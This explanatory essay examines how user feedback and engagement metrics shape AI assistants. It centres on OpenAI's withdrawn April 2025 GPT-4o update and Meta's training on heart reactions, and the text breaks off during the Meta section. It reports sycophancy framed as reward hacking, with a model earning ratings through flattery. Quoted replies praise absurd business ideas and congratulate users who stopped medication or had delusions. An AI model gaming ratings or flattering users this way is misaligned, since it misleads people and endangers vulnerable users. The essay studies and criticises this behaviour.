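# User feedback and deliberated norms in shaping AI assistants

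## How user feedback shapes an assistant, and what it counts

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Meta AI, is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. Further training shapes how frank, warm or cautious the model's answers are, and companies keep adjusting these traits after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of a single model, GPT‑4o, in the year since its launch.

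Users supply much of the evidence for these adjustments. They give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, keep or delete an edit the assistant proposed, or come back the next day. Raw user feedback consists of signals like these, which people give in ordinary use without being asked to reflect. Companies also watch engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o because of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. The episode raised the question of whether the quick reactions of hundreds of millions of people should set the standard for how an assistant behaves, or whether that standard needs a check from rules that people considered or debated before adopting them. Nobody has agreed to the standard that these reactions produce, and few users could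 describe how the reactions are combined.

### From a reaction to a changed model

OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from text and first trains it to imitate a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model moves toward whatever earns a high score, whether or not anyone intended that result.

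Any source of scores in this kind of training is called a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once to try to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. A program can check some of this, such as the result of a calculation. Helpfulness and likeability need a person's opinion, but people can't rate every response a model writes in training. The company therefore trains a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict how someone would rate a new response, and uses the predictions as scores.

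Those past ratings can come from paid raters or from the company's users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists user signals that could serve as ratings: thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and even whether the user returns the next day. Whichever signal the company picks, the reward model turns it into a single number per response. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that this number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface used to collect the rating.

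Even a minor signal can have wide effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Its engineers traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal scored responses with the creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The company had applied the reward only together with the Nerdy instructions, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses written without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to later training on some of the model's own outputs, which included the mentions of goblins. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings played no part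 in this, and mentioning goblins does little harm. But the engineers didn't know they were rewarding the habit until it had spread through several generations of models.

OpenAI also uses user feedback later, when it decides whether to release a new version. It first puts a candidate through fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with staff who know the Model Spec well. If the candidate looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new version and the others keep the old one. It then compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

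User reactions can shape an assistant even if no reward signal draws on them, because a company can use them to choose which model to release. For example, it might train ten candidates on the ratings of careful experts, then release the one that gets the most thumbs-up ratings from users. If user feedback is also used in training, this test is poorly suited to catching faults that the training caused, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

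### Paid raters and passing users

Reinforcement learning for assistants began with paid raters. For the project behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It screened them with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. This kind of work is slow, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of good preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

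User feedback costs the company nothing extra. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, add that it suits a company's commercial interest, since satisfied users use the product more, and that it promises answers fitted to each person. Han and colleagues make the more principled argument that an assistant meant to serve users should learn from them, because paid raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and what they reward may differ from what everyday users want. This argument has some merit. OpenAI's forty contractors are a narrow group, and even with shared instructions they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A user may also know things that no rater can know, such as whether the recipe worked or whether the advice suited their family.

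Paid raters and ordinary users give feedback under different conditions. A paid rater typically sees two responses to the same prompt and uses a guideline to pick the better one. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the standard changed with the instructions. A user in an ordinary chat sees one response, has no guideline, and is in the middle of something else. Williams and colleagues note that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company usually has no second response to the same prompt to compare.

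Users also have a stake in the answer. Someone who has just shown the assistant a business plan is unlikely to be a neutral judge of a reply that points out its flaws. The assistant has also read that person's messages, whereas it generally has no information about the contractor who will rate it. Williams and colleagues regard this as the main reason users' ratings are easier to game than contractors', since a model can learn what pleases a particular kind of person and recognize such a person from the conversation.

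Users react within seconds, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. Some failures users never see, such as when an assistant reports a booking that it failed to make. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant at Google, notes that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or content with one that is subtly wrong.

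### Counting reactions as votes

Aggregation means combining many people's preferences or ratings into one result by a fixed rule. An election does this openly. A company that averages thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and moves its assistant toward the higher average also does this, because the result is one default manner for everybody. In the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference." People don't call this procedure a vote, so they haven't had reason to ask the questions they ask about voting rules, starting with who takes part.

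Very few users rate an assistant's responses. Nam and colleagues followed 372 professional developers at Google for nine weeks, through about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The people who react are also not a random sample of users. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe them as mostly very satisfied or, far more often, very dissatisfied. They cite one deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, while an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. That estimate is a statistical reconstruction, and their own experiments simulate the feedback, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap arises because people with strong reactions are more likely to press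 the button, so counting presses gives strong feelings more weight than mild ones.

Frequent users get extra weight too. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users, of whom 100 visit every day and 100 visit on any given day with a probability of one half. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily users, even though daily users are only half of the population. A longer test makes the participants more representative, because a person who visits with probability *p* each day visits at least once in *k* days with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. After three days, nearly 88 of the 100 occasional users will have visited. But if the company counts reactions per visit or per message, daily users still account for two thirds of all visits, however long the test runs.

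Frequent users may also be more likely to give feedback. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback on ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but the association was weak, and the sample leaned toward young men and does not represent ChatGPT's users. People who do not use ChatGPT cannot give this feedback, even if its answers affect them.

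The buttons also limit what a person can express, because they don't record the reason for a rating. ChatGPT did offer a text box for explanations, but only 29% of those surveyed had ever used it, compared with 76% for the thumbs. Users wrote mostly about performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that the design discourages users from discussing an answer with one another and gives them no way to revise a rating after sending it, even if they later find out that the advice was bad.

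Finally, a user who receives a flattering reply does not see the candid one the assistant might have written, and so cannot prefer it. An A/B test does not change this, because each person in it gets only one version. Users can compare the two answers only when they are shown both side by side.

A made-up example shows how these features can combine. Suppose an assistant holds 1,000 conversations in which people show it their work, and it could answer all of them candidly or all of them with flattery. In 900 of the conversations, the users slightly prefer candor and give a thumbs-up to 2% of candid answers and 1% of flattering ones. In the other 100, the users love praise and give a thumbs-up to 2% of candid answers and 20% of flattering ones.

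| Conversations (illustration) | Thumbs-up if all answers are candid | Thumbs-up if all answers flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from users who lean toward candor | 18 | 9 |
| 100 from users who love praise | 2 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 29 |

Flattery gets 29 thumbs-up to candor's 20, even though nine conversations in ten favor candor. Users in the majority rarely rate anything, so their preference gives candor a lead of only nine thumbs-up, while the more enthusiastic minority gives flattery a lead of eighteen. Flattery would win if it earned a thumbs-up in more than 11% of those 100 minority conversations. A reward model trained on these ratings would predict a higher rating for flattery, and an A/B test that counted thumbs-up would confirm the prediction.

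The example leaves out thumbs-down, which could protect candor if the majority pressed it when the assistant flattered them. It also leaves out whether the company should count intensity. Sometimes it should, because if the 100 were people in distress and the 20% measured real relief, a rule that ignored them would be callous. But no one can tell from the totals alone whether people felt relief or vanity, or whether a small group reacts often or a large group reacts occasionally. Morandi and Viswanathan encountered a statistical version of this problem. When feedback was sparse, many combinations of true quality and readiness to click fit the same counts equally well, and their correction worked only after they added outside knowledge about how often people press each button.

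In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on comparisons between two answers, made by people who differ in ways the data do not record. They proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate's score depends on how often voters place it above each of the others. Here, the score of answer *a* is the average, over the possible answers *b*, of the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers *a* to *b*. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

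Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Each comparison between answers counts once, so the majority's mild preference outweighs the pressing need of low-income students, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out. The researchers also proved that no method using only such comparisons can always identify which answer does people the most good on average.

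This result concerns pairwise comparisons and does not apply to thumbs. The two ways of counting can go wrong in opposite directions. If the people in the illustration above had compared the candid answer with the flattering one, each choosing the kind they reward more often, candor would have won 90% of the comparisons. With thumbs, an excitable tenth of the users decides the outcome. With comparisons, the majority would outvote them, but it would also outvote a tenth with an urgent need. Which method is better depends on why people react as they do, and neither kind of data records that.

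### What the weights decide

Companies do not train on user feedback alone, so its influence depends on how much weight they give it relative to other signals. OpenAI says it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach the model how to apply them. Combining these signals in a weighted sum does not by itself ensure that the principles take priority over the ratings.

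Take another illustration, in which training uses two scores. The norm score measures how well an answer fits the company's rules, and the feedback score predicts how users will react. The total is

score = norm score + *w* × feedback score,

where *w* is a weight that the company chooses. Let a candid answer have a norm score of 0.9 and a feedback score of 0.4, and a flattering answer 0.6 and 0.8. With *w* at 0.5, candor leads by 1.1 to 1.0. With *w* at 1, flattery leads by 1.4 to 1.3. The two tie at 0.75, and above that weight training pushes the model toward flattery, although the rule against it is still in force and still lowers its score. The tipping point is the candid answer's lead on the norm score (0.3) divided by the flattering answer's lead on the feedback score (0.4).

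The division helps show how a company could cross the line without deciding to. The norm score may come from a reward model that is bad at detecting flattery. If it gave the flattering answer 0.8 instead of 0.6, candor's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the tipping point would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, with no change in the rules or in what users like. New signals may also combine to favor flattery. Suppose the company separately adds scores for thumbs and for return visits, each with a weight of 0.4, and both favor flattery by the same amount as before. Either one alone leaves candor ahead, so engineers who tested each change by itself would find nothing wrong. Together they have a weight of 0.8, and the flattering answer scores 1.24 to the candid answer's 1.22.

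A weight is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores it multiplies, since doubling every feedback score has the same effect as doubling *w*. An outsider told that a company gives user feedback "a weight of 0.1" could not tell from that number alone whether it was a little or a lot.

Real training shifts probabilities more gradually than this, and a model may learn to give answers that are both candid and kind and so score well on both signals, which is what the company hopes for when it combines them. The arithmetic applies when pleasing the user conflicts with following the rule. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contain no information about what those weights should be.

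### Considered judgment, deliberated norms and written norms

The norm score has to come from somewhere too. Three terms for its possible origins are easy to run together.

A considered judgment is a view that a person holds after having information, time and opposing reasons to weigh. One person can form it alone. For example, an author might enjoy an assistant's praise for a manuscript on Monday and give it a thumbs-up. By Friday, after receiving two rejections and rereading the manuscript, the author might wish the assistant had mentioned the slow first chapter. The author has then moved from a reaction to a considered judgment. The later view may still be wrong, but it draws on things the author could not have taken into account when giving the thumbs-up.

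A deliberated norm is a rule of behavior that people reach by exchanging reasons about it, and the participants have to hear from others whom the rule would affect. Cooper and Zafiroglu, drawing on theories of democracy, treat deliberation as a source of legitimacy separate from voting. In their account, a collective decision should reflect people's reasoning as well as their preferences, and participants should be open to changing their minds. A deliberating group may still finish with a vote, which aggregates its members' opinions, but by then the members have heard some objections to those opinions. A poll that asks a million people to click "agree" or "disagree" on proposed rules for chatbots is only aggregation if the respondents learned nothing and talked to nobody first.

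A written norm is a published rule for an assistant's behavior, regardless of who wrote it or how they decided on it. The Model Spec is a collection of written norms, but the confidential guidelines a company gives its paid raters do not count, because users and critics cannot read them.

Written norms vary in how much thought goes into them. A company's staff may spend months on a rule about flattery, studying hard cases and arguing over the wording. In that case only the staff have deliberated, not the public or the people who will live with the rule. Another company might publish a rule overnight, with hardly any thought, to quiet a scandal. A citizens' panel might deliberate for a weekend and agree on a recommendation that no company ever adopts. So when a company cites its norms against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it matters who gave reasons to whom, and what they knew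 at the time.

Cooper and Zafiroglu doubt that even good deliberation can achieve much if it is confined to rules for a model's outputs, because the company still decides what the product is for and how it works. A published rule also affects the assistant only if the company turns it into something that acts on the model: instructions for raters, a reward signal with enough weight, or a test that can stop a release.

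## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI already had a written norm against sycophancy when it released the GPT‑4o update, which it soon withdrew. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes OpenAI's Model Spec, which states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time," and that people who ask for criticism of their work should get "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise." But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured whether a model followed this norm.

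OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, a short one in the week of the withdrawal and a longer one on May 2. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

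### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." OpenAI published little else about the update because it expected users to find the change subtle.

Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote, and they posted screenshots. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Another proposed selling "literal 'shit on a stick.'" According to the technology site VentureBeat, ChatGPT called the product "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

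Other replies were more worrying. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) quotes the reply to a Reddit user who said he was going to stop taking his medication. It began, "I am so proud of you." Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medications and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a messenger from God.

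Screenshots like these show what the model could write but not how often it did. People post the most outrageous replies, and some posters were testing the model. VentureBeat describes one who pretended to have paranoid delusions. Such a test is still informative, since a person with real delusions could have typed the same words and received the same praise.

After monitoring usage and feedback over the weekend, OpenAI's staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, late on Sunday, April 27. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the two versions. In the old one, OpenAI told the model to "match the user's vibe," and in the new one, to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Willison first blamed the old wording for the problem, then added a correction because OpenAI had said it was not the cause. Yet Georgetown Law quotes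 Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects." The old instructions may have contributed to the problem without being its main cause.

OpenAI used the new instructions only as a stopgap. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but this affects a model's answers less than training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model. On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o. The switch took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

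### What caused the sycophancy

In its May 2 post, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, which affected the use of user feedback, the freshness of the data, and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The feedback changes included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check." The new signal had probably amplified the shift, since users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

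If this is right, the update worked like the weighted sum in the previous section, where new scores shift the total toward flattery even though the rule against it stays in force. But OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have" played a part. It did not report an experiment that isolated the causes. To isolate them, engineers would have to retrain the update with some of the changes left out and measure how sycophantic each version was. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight versions, and the update contained more than three. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

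Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account of the internal inquiry. On the Monday, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to review the components of the update. They concluded that they had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily in training. In its first post, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Joanne Jang, head of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

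Everyone at OpenAI who has given an explanation agrees that user feedback was involved, but it is still unclear whether feedback was enough by itself to cause the problem. If the thumbs signal alone caused it, OpenAI could fix it by giving that signal less weight. But if several harmless-looking changes caused it together, another combination could do the same without any thumbs data, and only a test of the finished model would catch it.

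It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. Willison was surprised to read that OpenAI had not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. However, the first post describes training models with thumbs ratings as the company's normal practice. Earlier models may have learned from the ratings in some other form, but neither post explains the difference.

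Georgetown Law classifies the episode as reward hacking, or raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the measure's purpose. OpenAI wanted the ratings as evidence of good answers, but a model can also earn high ratings by pleasing people. The ratings still have some value because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### The decision to release version HH

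Reward signals explain how OpenAI produced a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o, but the Times investigation is the better source on how the company decided to release it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had joined OpenAI in 2022 from the consumer software business. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial at the time because colleagues questioned why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

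For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT‑4o from slightly different recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team then tried HH in a hands-on session, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check." A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

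OpenAI's account is milder. In its May 2 post, the company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers had found the model slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review, but if it did, the managers knew more than OpenAI suggested in the post.

OpenAI launched the update because it had done well in tests and with users. The company describes the alternative as holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers," and concedes that launching was "the wrong call." The decision was not absurd at the time. A few staff members had misgivings about HH, whereas the people in the A/B test had used it for their own purposes and liked it. Staff can also have odd tastes, and this team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer.

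But the numbers had little bearing on the testers' complaint. OpenAI's fixed tests of behavior gave good results but did not cover sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model puts well-meaning users at risk. The A/B test counted ratings, preferences and use, all of which flattery can raise, so it could not distinguish people who found HH useful from people who enjoyed its praise. OpenAI also used these numbers to choose among several versions, so it could have picked a sycophantic one even if its engineers had never rewarded return visits in training.

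A published OpenAI rule also supported the testers' objection, and the company could have measured compliance with it. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone can download. OpenAI was developing its own tests and researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of this part of its release process. If managers had seen a sycophancy score alongside the A/B results, they might still have launched HH, but they would have had to argue that a measured breach of the company's own rule was acceptable, which is harder than overruling testers' impressions.

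### How users exposed the fault, and what OpenAI restored

The people who complained over that weekend were also users, and within about three days they had established what the A/B test had missed. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching when it changed its mind. These complaints differed from a thumbs-up because someone who posts on Reddit can attach the conversation and explain what is wrong with it, and others can try the same prompt and respond. Many of these users remembered how ChatGPT had replied a week earlier, so they could compare the two versions. They could also see that ChatGPT was telling other people they were geniuses, which made the praise less appealing.

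Like the people who press feedback buttons, these critics were not a random sample of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users," and neither of OpenAI's posts gives figures on what other users thought of HH. Most may have liked it, as the A/B testers had. OpenAI still withdrew it, giving more weight to a complaint that matched its own rule than to the preference it had measured.

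A subtler fault might have lasted longer. Praise for a soggy cereal cafe is easy to show in a screenshot, but users would have little to post if a model slightly shaded its advice toward what each of them hoped to hear. Georgetown Law reports that experts expect this more skillful kind of sycophancy.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company's posts described it as more balanced, but it was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest one, had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying." OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

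If the April update introduced the thumbs-based reward signal, as OpenAI says, that signal cannot explain why the March version flattered people. It may have made an existing tendency much worse, which fits OpenAI's word "amplifying." Something else had already pushed GPT‑4o toward flattery, perhaps other reward signals or earlier choices of versions that did well with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a series of updates in early 2025 increased ChatGPT use and made the chatbot act more like a friend and confidant. In March, Altman and other leaders were already getting emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

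The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. It had sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

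HH can't account for most of this. It was the default for about four days, while Raine's conversations about suicide began before its release and other cases unfolded over the spring and summer. If sycophancy contributed, it came mostly from the versions before and after HH. The cases also don't prove by themselves that ChatGPT caused the crises. The reporters had no comparison group, and people who are becoming unwell may turn to a chatbot more. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. Separately, OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

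The cases are stronger evidence about daily returns, the measure that had favored HH. Some of these people came back every day and stayed for hours, and a company using that measure would count them as satisfied users.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has published since

OpenAI's main promise, in the post of May 2, was to treat problems of behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It named hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, reliability and personality. It committed to blocking a launch on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals," even if the A/B tests looked good, so that a judgment like Model Behavior's could stop a release. The company also said that it would

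- add tests for sycophancy to its release process and check adherence to the Model Spec more thoroughly;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users volunteer to try versions early, in what it called an "alpha" phase;
- explain even small updates publicly, including their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, offer a choice of personalities, and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

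Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI made one such change for GPT‑5, which it released in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI reported that GPT‑5's main chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT‑4o (lower is better). In its early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

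OpenAI thus added a reward signal specifically for the rule against flattery and a test whose results outsiders could read. The improvement is large, but OpenAI does not say how common sycophancy was before, or how similar the scoring in the tests was to the scoring in training. If both scoring methods miss the same kinds of flattery, a model could learn those kinds undetected.

Sycophancy scores became hard to find after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contain none, nor does the safety chapter of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The company may still run the test internally, but without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5's gains have lasted.

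These documents do report on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI introduced this test in October 2025, along with one for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The two tests should catch some of the most dangerous sycophancy, such as validating delusions, but they would miss ordinary flattery of a novel or a business plan.

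They also give some idea of what OpenAI does when behavior gets worse. GPT‑5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on mental health (from 0.944 to 0.883) and emotional reliance (from 0.986 to 0.945). GPT‑5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, reports a statistically significant drop on simulated conversations about self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901 for the Sol version. OpenAI released all three models, noting for the last two that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in experiments with live users.

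This looks a little like April 2025, when good results from live users outweighed a warning from another source. But the 2025 results measured whether people liked the model, while these newer ones counted bad responses, which is much closer to what the tests are for. A lower score is also not necessarily a failing one. OpenAI builds the tests from unusually hard cases, and Sol's 0.901 was still better than the May version's 0.852. OpenAI does not state, in the safety results for any of the three models, how far a score would have to fall to block a launch.

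Live experiments are also weak evidence about rare harms. OpenAI warned in the addendum for GPT‑5.1 that such measurements have wide error bars. Suppose the old version gives a harmful response once in 100,000 messages, and the new version receives 200,000 messages during an A/B test. At the old rate, the company should expect two harmful responses. If the new version gives harmful responses twice as often, the company should expect four, but it still has nearly a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer and finding no increase.

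A newer method can test far more conversations before release. OpenAI's post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. A grading model then checks for faults. The paper behind the post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release, concentrating on faults whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a fault would become more or less common. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The company wrote in June 2026 that it was using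 those tests for launch decisions.

Difficult prompts remain useful for harms too rare to appear in a sample. The simulation is also fallible, and it underestimated one fault in GPT‑5.4 by a factor of 21. It regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it could miss flattery that builds up over many turns. The simulation would still be suitable for checking sycophancy, because the old and new models answer the same messages and the grading model can check for flattery whether or not the user would have liked it.

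Some of the other promises are easier to check. OpenAI now publishes system cards for fairly small updates, including what got worse, and by the fall of 2025 users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. These behavioral tests can stop a release, at least an internal one. However, OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's hacking skills and ability to act on its own. The alignment results it published concern whether the model deceives people or oversteps its permissions, and do not include a score for sycophancy.

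It is unknown whether OpenAI has ever blocked a launch because a model was too flattering. It publishes system cards for models it releases, so a blocked version would not appear in them. The cards for GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.3 Instant do not mention what hands-on testers thought or whether there was an alpha phase. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the April update and what score would have been good enough for release. OpenAI's two posts answer neither question.

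OpenAI also continued to value return visits. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT‑5 was cold, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees and wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

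## Meta's training on Love reactions

OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates the effect of users' ratings on GPT‑4o, but researchers at Meta ran a similar experiment with their own assistant, Meta AI. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how strongly training rewarded heart reactions from users, then randomly assigned users to one of the three. They published the reward weights, the results and some of the conversations that went wrong.

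Meta's researchers favor learning from users over paid raters because, they argue, at Meta's scale "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator" but to give the people using the assistant something useful, enjoyable and trustworthy. They call the Love reaction a practical proxy for these qualities and do not claim that it measures them directly. Their approach therefore depends on choosing a reaction that correlates with something users will still value later.

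### Choosing the heart

To give a response a Love reaction, which is a heart emoji, a user has to press and hold on the message and then pick the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, plainly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention to check the correlation with satisfaction, counting new users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They then ran a logistic regression relating users' first-day reactions to retention, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they sent that day.

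An increase of ten percentage points in the share of responses that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, an odds ratio of 1.08. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving, so if 40% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 42%. The researchers chose the heart because it had the strongest positive association with retention. They also read examples and found that users tended to give hearts to encouraging responses.

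This link may exist because people who already like chatbots both give hearts on the first day and return the next week, whatever the assistant writes. It therefore does not show that writing responses that get more hearts would bring people back.

### Predicting hearts

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a model that always predicted no heart would be right about 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's response, and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart or 0 if not.

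The zeros are ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction of this kind as the joint result of whether the user liked the response and whether the user took the trouble to react. In symbols,

P(heart) = P(user likes the response) × P(user reacts, given that they like it).

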